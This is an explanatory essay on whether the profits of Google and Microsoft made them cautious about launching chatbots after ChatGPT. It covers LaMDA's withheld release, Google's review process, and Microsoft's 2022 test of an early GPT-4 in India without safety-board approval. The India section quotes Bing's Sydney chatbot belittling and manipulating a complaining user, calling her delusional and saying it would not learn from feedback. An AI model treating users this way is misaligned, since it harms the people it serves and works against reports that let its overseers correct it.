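# How Google and Microsoft rushed out AI chatbots after ChatGPT despite large profits

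## The two companies, their profits and the claim that money buys caution

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot added to its search engine, in February 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same month and opened it to the public in March. Both launches followed the sudden success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI, a San Francisco company with about 300 staff, had released on 30 November 2022. Journalists later reported that both firms went ahead despite objections from reviewers, ethics staff or partners.

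Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were among the most profitable companies in the world when they launched their chatbots. Their launches are therefore a test of the common belief that a company with large profits will take its time over a product that might do harm.

### What OpenAI released

The core of such a chatbot is a large language model, a program that predicts text. Engineers train a very large neural network, a mathematical structure loosely based on the connections in a brain, on an enormous body of human writing. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes the result as a statistical map of how likely any group of words is to appear next to any other in a given context. The program writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text, a procedure that doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true.

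Further training turns the model into a chatbot, and OpenAI (2022) described the steps in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and over several rounds it adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

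The same post listed the product's faults. ChatGPT, the company wrote, "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". False statements that a language model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. OpenAI said they were hard to fix because the reinforcement step had no source of truth to score against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate human answers also caused problems, since the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the trainers could only write down what they themselves knew. The company also warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias.

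OpenAI called the launch a "research preview". Companies often use that label for releases to a restricted group of users, but anyone could sign up for this one for free. OpenAI defended the launch as "iterative deployment", its term for putting a system into use, gathering reports of what goes wrong, and applying the lessons to the next one. Google had had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021 but had kept it from the general public.

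OpenAI's managers did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that he had doubted the public release would work. More than a million people tried it within five days. By the end of December it had 57 million users, according to ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank in Washington. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January, faster growth than any earlier consumer application had achieved. TikTok had needed about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS relied on web-traffic data from an outside firm, Similarweb, so this well-known figure is only a rough estimate, though even a large error would leave ChatGPT well ahead of TikTok and Instagram.

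### Two rich firms and a poor one

Alphabet set out its position in its annual report for 2022. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) covers the twelve months to 30 June 2022, the company's last full financial year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI, as a private company, published no accounts, but Kahn saw documents with its projections for the year.

| | Alphabet, 2022 | Microsoft, year to June 2022 | OpenAI, 2022 (projected) |
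|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $282.8bn | $198.3bn | just under $0.03bn |
| Operating profit | $74.8bn | $83.4bn | loss of about $0.5bn |
| Operating margin | 26% | 42% | negative |
| Cash and short-term investments | $113.8bn | $104.8bn | no figure |
| Research and development | $39.5bn | $24.5bn | no figure |

The OpenAI column needs a caution because the $544.5m net loss that Kahn gives probably leaves out the company's small revenue. It equals the total of the costs projected in the documents, which were $416.45m for computing and data, $89.31m for staff and $38.75m for other costs. The Information, citing three unnamed people, later put the loss at around $540m, roughly double the year before. OpenAI has continued to spend more than it earns, with costs of $34bn against revenue of $13bn in 2025, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

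Alphabet and Microsoft were the incumbents, the established firms whose markets a newcomer might disrupt. Each earned OpenAI's whole projected budget for 2022 in under three days of operating profit. Alphabet also spent $59.3bn that year on buying back its own shares. Companies return money to shareholders when managers see no more pressing use for it, so buybacks are a fair measure of financial slack, the profits and cash beyond what a firm needs to keep running. That slack could pay for delay or extra testing. Microsoft had a similar amount. By Kahn's estimate, its total investment of $13bn in OpenAI equalled 15% of one year's pretax profit.

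Google had more to lose than Microsoft. Its search engine and a few smaller properties brought in $162.5bn, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue, nearly all of it from advertisers. Microsoft earned most of its money from cloud computing, office software and Windows. Its search and news advertising grew by $2.3bn, or 25%, which implies a total of between $11bn and $12bn, about 6% of revenue. Google handled more than 90% of the world's searches and Bing about 3%. A competitive threat here means a rival's product that managers believe could take away an existing business or a large new one. For Google, the business at risk was its existing one. The New York Times, in a report that Deccan Herald reprinted in January 2023, wrote that ChatGPT looked as if it could be the first notable threat to Google's search business in decades. As OpenAI's partner, Microsoft had little to fear from ChatGPT and a great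 deal to gain from moving before Google.

Alphabet also showed signs of strain. Its revenue grew by 10% in 2022, but its operating profit fell by 5% and its margin dropped from 31% to 26%. In the last quarter, revenue rose only 1% on the year before and operating profit fell from $22bn to $18bn, according to Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q4 & FY 2022 Revenue Up YoY Although Macro Issues Persist*. Advertising sales on Google's YouTube shrank by about 8%, according to calculations from the company's filings in MBI Deep Dives' *Alphabet 4Q'22 Earnings Update*. Alphabet's shares lost about 39% of their value over 2022. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT's release. The shares dropped 12% in the five weeks between the release and New Year's Day, according to Kahn (2023) in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*.

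In January 2023 Alphabet said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 6% of its workforce, and expected to pay between $1.9bn and $2.3bn in severance and related costs. Microsoft also cut jobs that month, and its later accounts show a one-off charge of $1.2bn against operating income in its second quarter, which ended in December 2022.

Both firms were still rich enough to be a fair test of the claim that money buys caution. Even in its bad quarter, Alphabet earned $18bn from operations, and it ended the year with $113.8bn in cash and securities that it could quickly sell. Its managers had reason to worry about growth and shareholders, but not about whether the company could pay for another six months of testing.

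### The claim, step by step

According to the argument that money buys caution, a rich firm will be careful because it has the money and time for careful work before a release.

Developing AI carefully takes staff and computing power, and a developer who waits may lose the advantage of being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe what this care involves in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI. A developer has to test a system's safety and security while building it and study its likely social effects before release. It must also be willing to abandon a project that falls short, or to hold a system back until it has evidence that the risk is acceptable.

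The claim that money buys caution is half right. A rich firm can pay for the tests, and unlike a struggling one, it can meet its payroll for years without a new product. But cash does not stop a rival from winning over customers in the meantime. A firm's lead time is how long it can wait before a rival offers something as good or better, and a company with a hundred billion dollars in the bank can still have very little lead time.

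The third step, from "can" to "will", needs a motive, and the best candidate comes from the economics of product safety. A firm that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades bears many of the consequences of its own carelessness, because an unsafe product damages its reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome rules. Askell and colleagues set out this reasoning, and it seems to apply most strongly to firms like Alphabet and Microsoft, which have famous names to protect and enough money to be worth suing. A startup with a few months of cash left may gamble because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. On this view, financial slack pays for testing and removes the desperation that leads people to skip it. Askell and colleagues add, however, that customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can tell that it is unsafe, and with complex AI systems most of them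 cannot.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that competition may push developers to release models sooner and skimp on safety research. If a few companies controlled the most capable models, they could take fuller account of the risks of accident and misuse, and outsiders would find them easier to monitor. A monopoly might even be preferable to an all-out race if the dominant developer were responsible. But monopoly profits also pay for faster progress towards more powerful models, which can go wrong in more ways. Vipra and Korinek do not settle which effect is larger, and they recommend that governments hold the leading developers to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities.

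In this second argument, the lack of a close rival restrains the dominant firm, and the profits are a by-product. Askell and colleagues argue similarly in a footnote that the further ahead the front-runner in a race is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. The two explanations are normally hard to distinguish, since a firm without close rivals usually has both high profits and a long lead. But in the winter of 2022, Google still had its profits, while its managers could no longer assume that nobody else would offer the public a good chatbot first. If profits had been restraining Google, the arrival of ChatGPT should have changed little.

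### Three versions of the claim

People who say that money buys caution may mean any of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

People who claim that money buys caution may mean that any firm with enough financial slack will be careful. A single rich firm that cuts a corner would refute this. Defenders usually reply that the firm did not have enough slack after all, but that reply can explain away any counterexample unless someone sets in advance how much is enough. It seems reasonable to count cash reserves of more than $100bn and an operating profit of more than $70bn a year as enough.

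People who say that money buys caution may instead mean that a firm can't afford to be careful without spare money. That would still allow rich firms to be careless, so nothing Google or Microsoft did in 2023 could count against the claim. A firm that was losing money but still held a product back, or paid for a full review it could have skipped, would refute it.

The most modest reading is that slack makes caution more likely. Most people would probably settle for this reading if pressed, but it is by far the hardest to test. Suppose rich firms cut corners in three launches out of ten and poor firms in six. Rich firms would then cut corners half as often but still have plenty of bad launches, so one or two counterexamples cannot refute the claim. A proper test would compare many launches by firms that differ in wealth but face similar rivals and laws. Researchers have tried such comparisons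 in older industries, but the history of chatbots is too short for them. Studying a few launches closely can still help, because it may show whether anyone inside the firm proposed spending money on a delay and, if so, what decided the matter.

### What counts as cutting a corner

All three versions need a fixed meaning for carelessness, or any launch that ends badly will look careless in hindsight. Here, a firm cuts a corner if it skips or shortens a review that its own rules or habits called for, overrules an objection from a partner or from people responsible for managing the product's risks, or releases a product with a fault it already knows about. A fault that nobody had found does not count, even if it later embarrasses the firm.

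Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Someone at a large company will oppose almost any launch, so an overruled objection matters more when it came from a person whose job was to judge the risk and who gave reasons. A shortened review is meaningful only if there is a record of how long such reviews normally took. Known faults are the easiest sign to prove but the weakest on their own, because every chatbot of the period hallucinated and every developer knew it. By this measure, OpenAI's own launch post is evidence that it cut a corner with ChatGPT. Judging a known fault also requires knowing how serious it was, whether the company told its users, and how many people it gave access to before fixing it.

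The definition also does not settle whether a release was a mistake. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that some faults appear only when the public uses a system. Where that is true, more months of private testing may help little, and a company that cuts its review short can turn out to have judged well. But a rich firm that does so still contradicts the claim that rich firms take the time, even if no harm follows.

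## Google keeps its chatbots from the public, 2020 to 2022

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its executives repeatedly refused to let the public use it. Alphabet was about as profitable in 2021 as in 2022, but in 2021 no rival had yet released a chatbot that worried Google's managers.

### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. In January 2020, Google described it in a paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), but did not release the chatbot to the public. The model, called Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. For each reply, the program drew 20 candidate answers at random from its predictions and returned the most probable one.

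The researchers paid people to chat with Meena and mark whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They included the second question because "I don't know" makes sense as a reply to almost anything. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, against 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two well-known older chatbots. An earlier version of Meena had repeated itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations, in one case telling a user over and over that it would love to go to Japan.

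These scores measured only conversation, and the researchers published no safety score. During the tests, a separate program filtered out replies that might be offensive, so the published conversations do not show how often Meena produced them. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in the company's announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, that Google was not releasing a demo to outsiders for the time being because safety and bias were difficult to deal with.

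### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and made it larger. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a version trained on 1.56 trillion words, with 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena had.

LaMDA generated several candidate replies, dropped those that scored below a safety threshold and ranked the rest by quality. The researchers also trained it to check factual claims by sending queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to revise its draft based on the results. In one example, the draft included a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. The searches found no support for this, and the final reply mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement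 instead.

The table compares the largest model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples that people have labelled.

| Share of replies that raters judged to | Before fine-tuning | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| make sense in context | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| be specific to the context | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| be interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| break none of the safety rules | 88.0% | 95.2% |
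| have support in a known source (factual replies only) | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The safety test used 1,458 messages from conversations in which people had been asked to raise sensitive subjects or provoke the model. LaMDA's replies to about 70 of them broke at least one rule. Ordinary users provoke a chatbot less often than testers do, but Google was considering LaMDA for its voice assistant, which had more than 500 million users a month. With that many users, even a low rate of bad replies would produce a large number of them.

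LaMDA's factual results were worse. More than a quarter of its replies that made claims about the world had no support in a known source. In one conversation, it correctly told a user that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the Moon, but then said he had brought back moon rock.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their testers found common faults but missed rare ones. They also acknowledged that their single safety score combined many kinds of harm and missed those that build up slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. They described their work as a recipe for eventually making versions fit for a product. By January 2022, Google had measured LaMDA's main faults and knew they were not fixed.

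### The requests that executives refused

The fullest account of the refusals is a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It relies largely on unnamed current and former employees, but Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the Meena chatbot until 2020, spoke on the record. According to Nemade, the Meena team proposed a limited release, as OpenAI had done with an earlier model, and Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

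De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not open it to the public. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, showed two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Pichai later asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left at the end of 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbot in 2022.

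A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. He also said there was a gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day.

Google apparently came close to releasing a version of its LaMDA chatbot in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, has said that it considered a launch at its conference that May but dropped the idea when his claim that the chatbot was sentient caused controversy inside the firm. Lemoine is the only source for this account. Google called his claim of sentience baseless and fired him that summer for disclosing confidential information.

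In August 2022 Google let some members of the public try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Unlike ChatGPT at its launch, the app required users to join a waitlist and offered a few narrow demos instead of open conversation. In one demo, the user typed in a complicated goal and LaMDA listed suggestions for reaching it.

### How launch review worked

Google's reviewers used seven AI principles that the company had published in June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse images from Pentagon drones. The list, which Search Engine Land reproduces, includes avoiding unfair bias and being "built and tested for safety". The principles set no numerical standard, so someone had to decide whether a safety score of 95% was good enough.

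According to Google, any team could ask for advice from the Responsible Innovation team, led by Jen Gennai, which also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas. Reviewers weighed likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists in fields such as privacy and security, applied precedents from earlier cases and decided whether the project should go ahead. Decisions that might affect several products went to a council of senior executives, apparently the Advanced Technology Review Council.

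Google's reviewers did reject some projects. Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, VentureBeat reported, and held back general-purpose facial recognition software. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other businesses, had its own committees. After weeks of discussion, one of them rejected a plan to use AI in lending, because the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias, according to *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal. Google also blocked new features for analysing emotions. Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud, told Fortune (2022) that Google had declined to build a system to judge callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice.

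The process had little outside supervision. Google set up an external advisory council in 2019 but decided to end it that year, according to a note dated 4 April at the top of its announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019).

Accounts conflict on whether Google required ethics reviews. Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* describes a central team dedicated to ethical reviews of new AI before launch. But two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary, according to Insurance Journal's reprint, *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). They said review by Gennai's team was mandatory only for research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. If they were right, Google's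 restraint over Meena and LaMDA depended more on what senior executives wanted than on a binding rule.

### Was the reason safety?

The most persuasive evidence that safety mattered is that Google cited safety and bias when it announced Meena in January 2020, long before critics accused it of falling behind. Nemade's account supports this, and there is little reason to suspect Nemade of trying to flatter the executives who refused, since Nemade later welcomed the faster pace that followed ChatGPT. Three other people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that Google had judged Meena too risky. Communications Today reprinted the report as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

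By the time ChatGPT appeared, Gennai's team had also recorded worries that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people tend to treat humanlike software as a person, and a few months later Lemoine did so in public.

At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a startup and so was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Pichai added that people have to be able to trust Google's answers. Both men had an obvious reason to present a missed opportunity as a deliberate choice. But Dean also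 said that factual accuracy was essential for anything like search, which fits the results Google had published eleven months earlier.

Askell and colleagues expect established firms to be careful because they fear for their reputations, which is different from being concerned for their users. Google had reason for this fear. In 2015 its photo service had labelled pictures of a Black software developer and a friend as gorillas, and a year later Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay over racist posts. But fear for its reputation makes a company careful only about harms that outsiders notice and blame on it. It gives managers little reason to worry about a user's slowly growing dependence, and it can turn them against employees who draw attention to a risk.

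### Critics inside the company

In late 2020, Google blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text. Gebru has said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Mitchell lost her job in February 2021, after the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account.

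More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg the affair was a turning point. Some who stayed in ethics work wondered how to do it without risking their jobs. Google promised in 2021 to double the size of the ethics team. It wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that "after a prominent researcher left" it had made its research review more consistent and transparent.

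Another dispute followed in January 2022. According to the Times, Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper arguing mathematically that the largest models are more vulnerable to attack and pose unusual privacy risks. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, and El Mhamdi published through a French university instead. An executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy problems.

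These events weaken the idea that Google's managers wanted to know as much as possible about the risks, though they don't count as cutting corners on a launch, because no unsafe product reached the public. The managers did not suppress all discussion of the risks. The LaMDA paper, which discusses bias and other harms at length, came out in the same month as the dispute with El Mhamdi. Perhaps managers tolerated warnings that came with a remedy more readily than warnings that questioned the technology itself, but a handful of papers is too few to be sure.

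Gebru argued that Google was slow to release its chatbots because it had no business incentive strong enough to justify risking its reputation, and that those who warned of harm had never had much power. Her comments appeared in a Washington Post report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

### The search business and the replacement effect

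Google had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that gives a single answer has much less room for advertisements than a page of search results. The Post reported that employees had sent memos for years proposing to add chat to search, but also understood that it could reduce advertising space and make Google liable for harmful or plagiarised answers. People familiar with the company told the Journal that executives feared for its reputation and its search advertising.

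Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and now runs Microsoft's AI business, says in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that perhaps half the people at Google were sceptics. He recalls them objecting that LaMDA would never be safe and that it would undermine search. He was speaking years later as an executive at a rival, but his account agrees with what others told the newspapers.

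The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that a monopolist may have less reason than a newcomer to develop a better product, because part of what it earns from the new product replaces what it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a company earns $100m a year from a search engine and has no serious rival. It could launch a chatbot that would bring in $120m a year, but its users would abandon the search engine. Its revenue would rise by only $20m, so if the chatbot cost $30m a year to run, the company would end up $10m a year worse off. A newcomer with no search engine to lose would make $90m a year from the same chatbot. The monopolist would therefore hold back a product that a newcomer would rush to sell, even if both considered it perfectly safe.

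The company has more reason to launch a chatbot when a rival is about to launch one. Suppose it would then keep only $40m of its profits if it did nothing, but would earn $80m if it offered a chatbot too. Launching would bring in an extra $40m for the same $30m in costs. Protecting its old profits is no longer a good reason to wait, since the rival will take many of them anyway.

Arrow's reasoning about the incentive to invent also applies to the decision to launch a chatbot that Google had already invented. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites these years as evidence that rich firms are careful. A company that cared only about its search profits would have kept LaMDA private until a competitor appeared and then released a chatbot quickly, and so would a company that sincerely cared about safety but cared more about losing its market.

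Google's refusals that had little to do with search are more informative. Meena in 2020 was a small-talk program that often repeated itself, and letting a few researchers try it would hardly have reduced Google's advertising revenue. The facial recognition, lending and emotion-analysis projects would have brought in new revenue without displacing search. Google turned them down, which suggests that its reviewers could stop a product on ethical grounds, at least when the sums at stake were small. However, Google and other firms told Reuters that acting responsibly was also in their financial interest, as Claims Journal reported.

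Meta, Facebook's owner, was also a very large technology company, but it had no search engine to protect. In August 2022 it released a chatbot called BlenderBot and kept it online after it made racist comments. That November it released Galactica, a model that wrote summaries of scientific research, and withdrew it after three days of criticism. The contrast with Google is consistent with the replacement effect, but the companies differed in many other ways, so one comparison cannot settle whether that effect explains why Google held back.

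Google did demonstrate the technology internally, though. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, told the Journal that the company had been demonstrating search products with tools like LaMDA to its own staff since early 2022. Some of the hesitation may have been about quality more than safety or advertising. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said in February 2023 that Google "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet", according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*.

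Google's managers probably had several reasons to wait, including concern about safety. But before ChatGPT, keeping LaMDA private also suited the search business, so the managers rarely had to give up much money for safety. Their restraint in those years is therefore weak evidence of what they would do when delay became expensive.

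## Microsoft tests its search chatbot in India before the safety board clears it, 2022

Before ChatGPT existed, Microsoft already had a procedure for reviewing powerful AI models, but it failed to follow it in 2022. That year, it tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on Bing search users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly. The missing approval became public only in 2024, and Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4.

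### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a policy paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to. They agreed that a model above certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, needs a review before its first release or before its use in a product.

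For each review, staff prepare detailed files on how they looked for, measured and tried to reduce risks. The files may cover adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. The board also considers what the model can do, since developers often don't know this in advance. Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of the product built on the model, where it can add safeguards such as filters.

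Outsiders could not tell how capable a model had to be to need the board's approval. In August 2024 two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking what the threshold was and how the board decided. There was confusion inside OpenAI too. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Altman wrote in an internal message that the company's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed this.

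Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models that had gone through the board's review, so there is less doubt about that model. The dispute is about what Microsoft did with an early version before the review.

### From the first Sydney trials to GPT-4

Microsoft's search chatbot predates GPT-4. Between 2017 and 2021, the company worked on separate chatbots for different websites and services, then moved towards a single one code-named Sydney, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. Microsoft says it began testing Sydney in India in late 2020. Public tests inside Bing followed in a small number of countries in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), which also draws on The Verge. The safety board did not exist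 when the trials began, and the chatbot ran on older models at the time.

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft a new model. Jordi Ribas, who led Microsoft's work on search and AI, later wrote that seeing it "inspired us to explore how to integrate the GPT capabilities" into Bing. Microsoft then built Prometheus, a system that combined OpenAI's next model with up-to-date search results.

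Microsoft put an early GPT-4 into its Bing test in India later that year, but the exact date is uncertain. Warren and Trahan give only the year. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* places a test in India and Indonesia between November and January, though its reporters wrote in early 2023, before they knew about the missing approval. A complaint from one of the users is the best clue to the date.

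### The complaint of 23 November

On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's official support forum under the title "This AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Gupta wrote that the chatbot had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta talked about reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed", according to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. It called sharing screenshots futile and suggested that Gupta was delusional or paranoid. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply, "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

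Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta had also provoked the chatbot by swearing at it and threatening to expose it. That makes the replies less surprising, but a search engine has many angry users, and a company preparing to offer them a chatbot needs to know how the chatbot will respond to them.

The customer service representative did not seem to know the chatbot existed, and asked whether the post was about "a Bing issue". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, Semafor reported. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus found another post, from 5 December, that showed the same manipulative manner.

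Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine, but their date is a good reason to believe them. They closely resemble the replies that made Bing Chat notorious after its public launch, and Gupta posted them almost three months before the press reported those conversations, so Gupta could not have copied them. The forum is now offline, but an archived copy survives.

Gupta was probably talking to the unapproved version, though Microsoft has not confirmed this. In its statements about the Indian trials, Microsoft mentions only "earlier models", which could mean the older technology from 2020. But by November the company had been working with OpenAI's new model for some months, and the public version of Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, misbehaved in the same way as Gupta's chatbot.

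### What Microsoft said in 2023

Few people noticed the complaint until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, found it and Marcus publicised it. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had just tweeted that nobody had complained during a year of trials in several countries. According to Semafor, Parakhin later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints in its analysis.

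Caitlin Roulston, a communications director at Microsoft, told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name and that lessons from India had helped the company develop the new Bing. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes a vaguer statement that testing had begun "more than a year ago". When Fortune asked about Gupta's conversation, Microsoft did not comment and referred the magazine to a blog post by Ribas. These statements were accurate about how the trials began, but they did not mention GPT-4 or the safety board, and they gave readers no reason to suspect that Microsoft had since added a new and much more powerful model to the trials.

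Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that month that problems of this kind "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a reasonable defence of trying a chatbot on a small number of people first, and it resembles OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. But that argument depends on the company noticing what its testers report. A user in India described the fault in detail on Microsoft's website, and there is no sign that the report reached anyone who could act on it before the launch about eleven weeks later.

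In October 2023 Microsoft presented the safety board to the British government as an example of its care. It said the board's review had covered GPT-4 and that experts had repeatedly tried to break Bing Chat before the limited preview. Both claims may well be true, but Microsoft did not mention there that it had used an early GPT-4 in India before the review was complete.

### The admission and the later evidence

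The accusation that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it became public on 4 June 2024, when Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported on a group of current and former OpenAI employees who believed the company was putting growth ahead of safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identifies Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, as one of them. Warren and Trahan cite Roose's article for the claim about the test.

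Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft then reversed its position. Madhyamam dates the reversal to April 2026, which must be wrong because Warren and Trahan's letter of 8 August 2024 already refers to "Microsoft's admission". The admission is the strongest evidence for the lapse, since Microsoft had nothing to gain from making it.

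OpenAI's directors had apparently learned of the test by accident. The newsletter article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book on the company, which Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published in 2025. Hagey wrote that Altman had not told the directors about the test. According to the same account, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that it had approved only one.

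A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added more detail in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that it drew on memos by OpenAI staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the investigation in *OpenAI #16* on how Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of the test. As McCauley left a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

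Madhyamam's summary of the investigation adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If so, Microsoft overruled its partner as well as skipping a review, but Madhyamam got the date of the admission wrong, which makes this claim less reliable. Farrow and Marantz call the software an early version of ChatGPT, while Warren and Trahan call it GPT-4. Both pairs are probably describing the same chatbot, since few people outside OpenAI distinguished carefully between the model and the product.

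Many of these details come from people who had fallen out with Altman. McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss him in November 2023 and left the board after he returned. Their accounts are the main evidence for what Altman concealed, so a reader who distrusts them may reasonably doubt that part of the story, but Microsoft's admission supports the rest.

The test came up in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he had helped found, of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024. She testified that Microsoft had bypassed the safety board when it deployed GPT-4 in India, according to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoRank. Piedmont Exedra reported that she also described OpenAI turning from research towards commercial products.

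Campbell did not think the model had posed a major risk, but she cared about the precedent. Her concession about the risk is more believable because it did not help Musk's lawyers, who wanted to show that OpenAI had neglected safety. It also fits the known harm, which amounts to some unpleasant messages.

Her worry about precedent is still serious. A review is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a company that skips it cannot know beforehand that skipping it was safe. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo. He said that if Altman had released the model without a review and misled others about whether it needed one, a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

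### A lapse before ChatGPT

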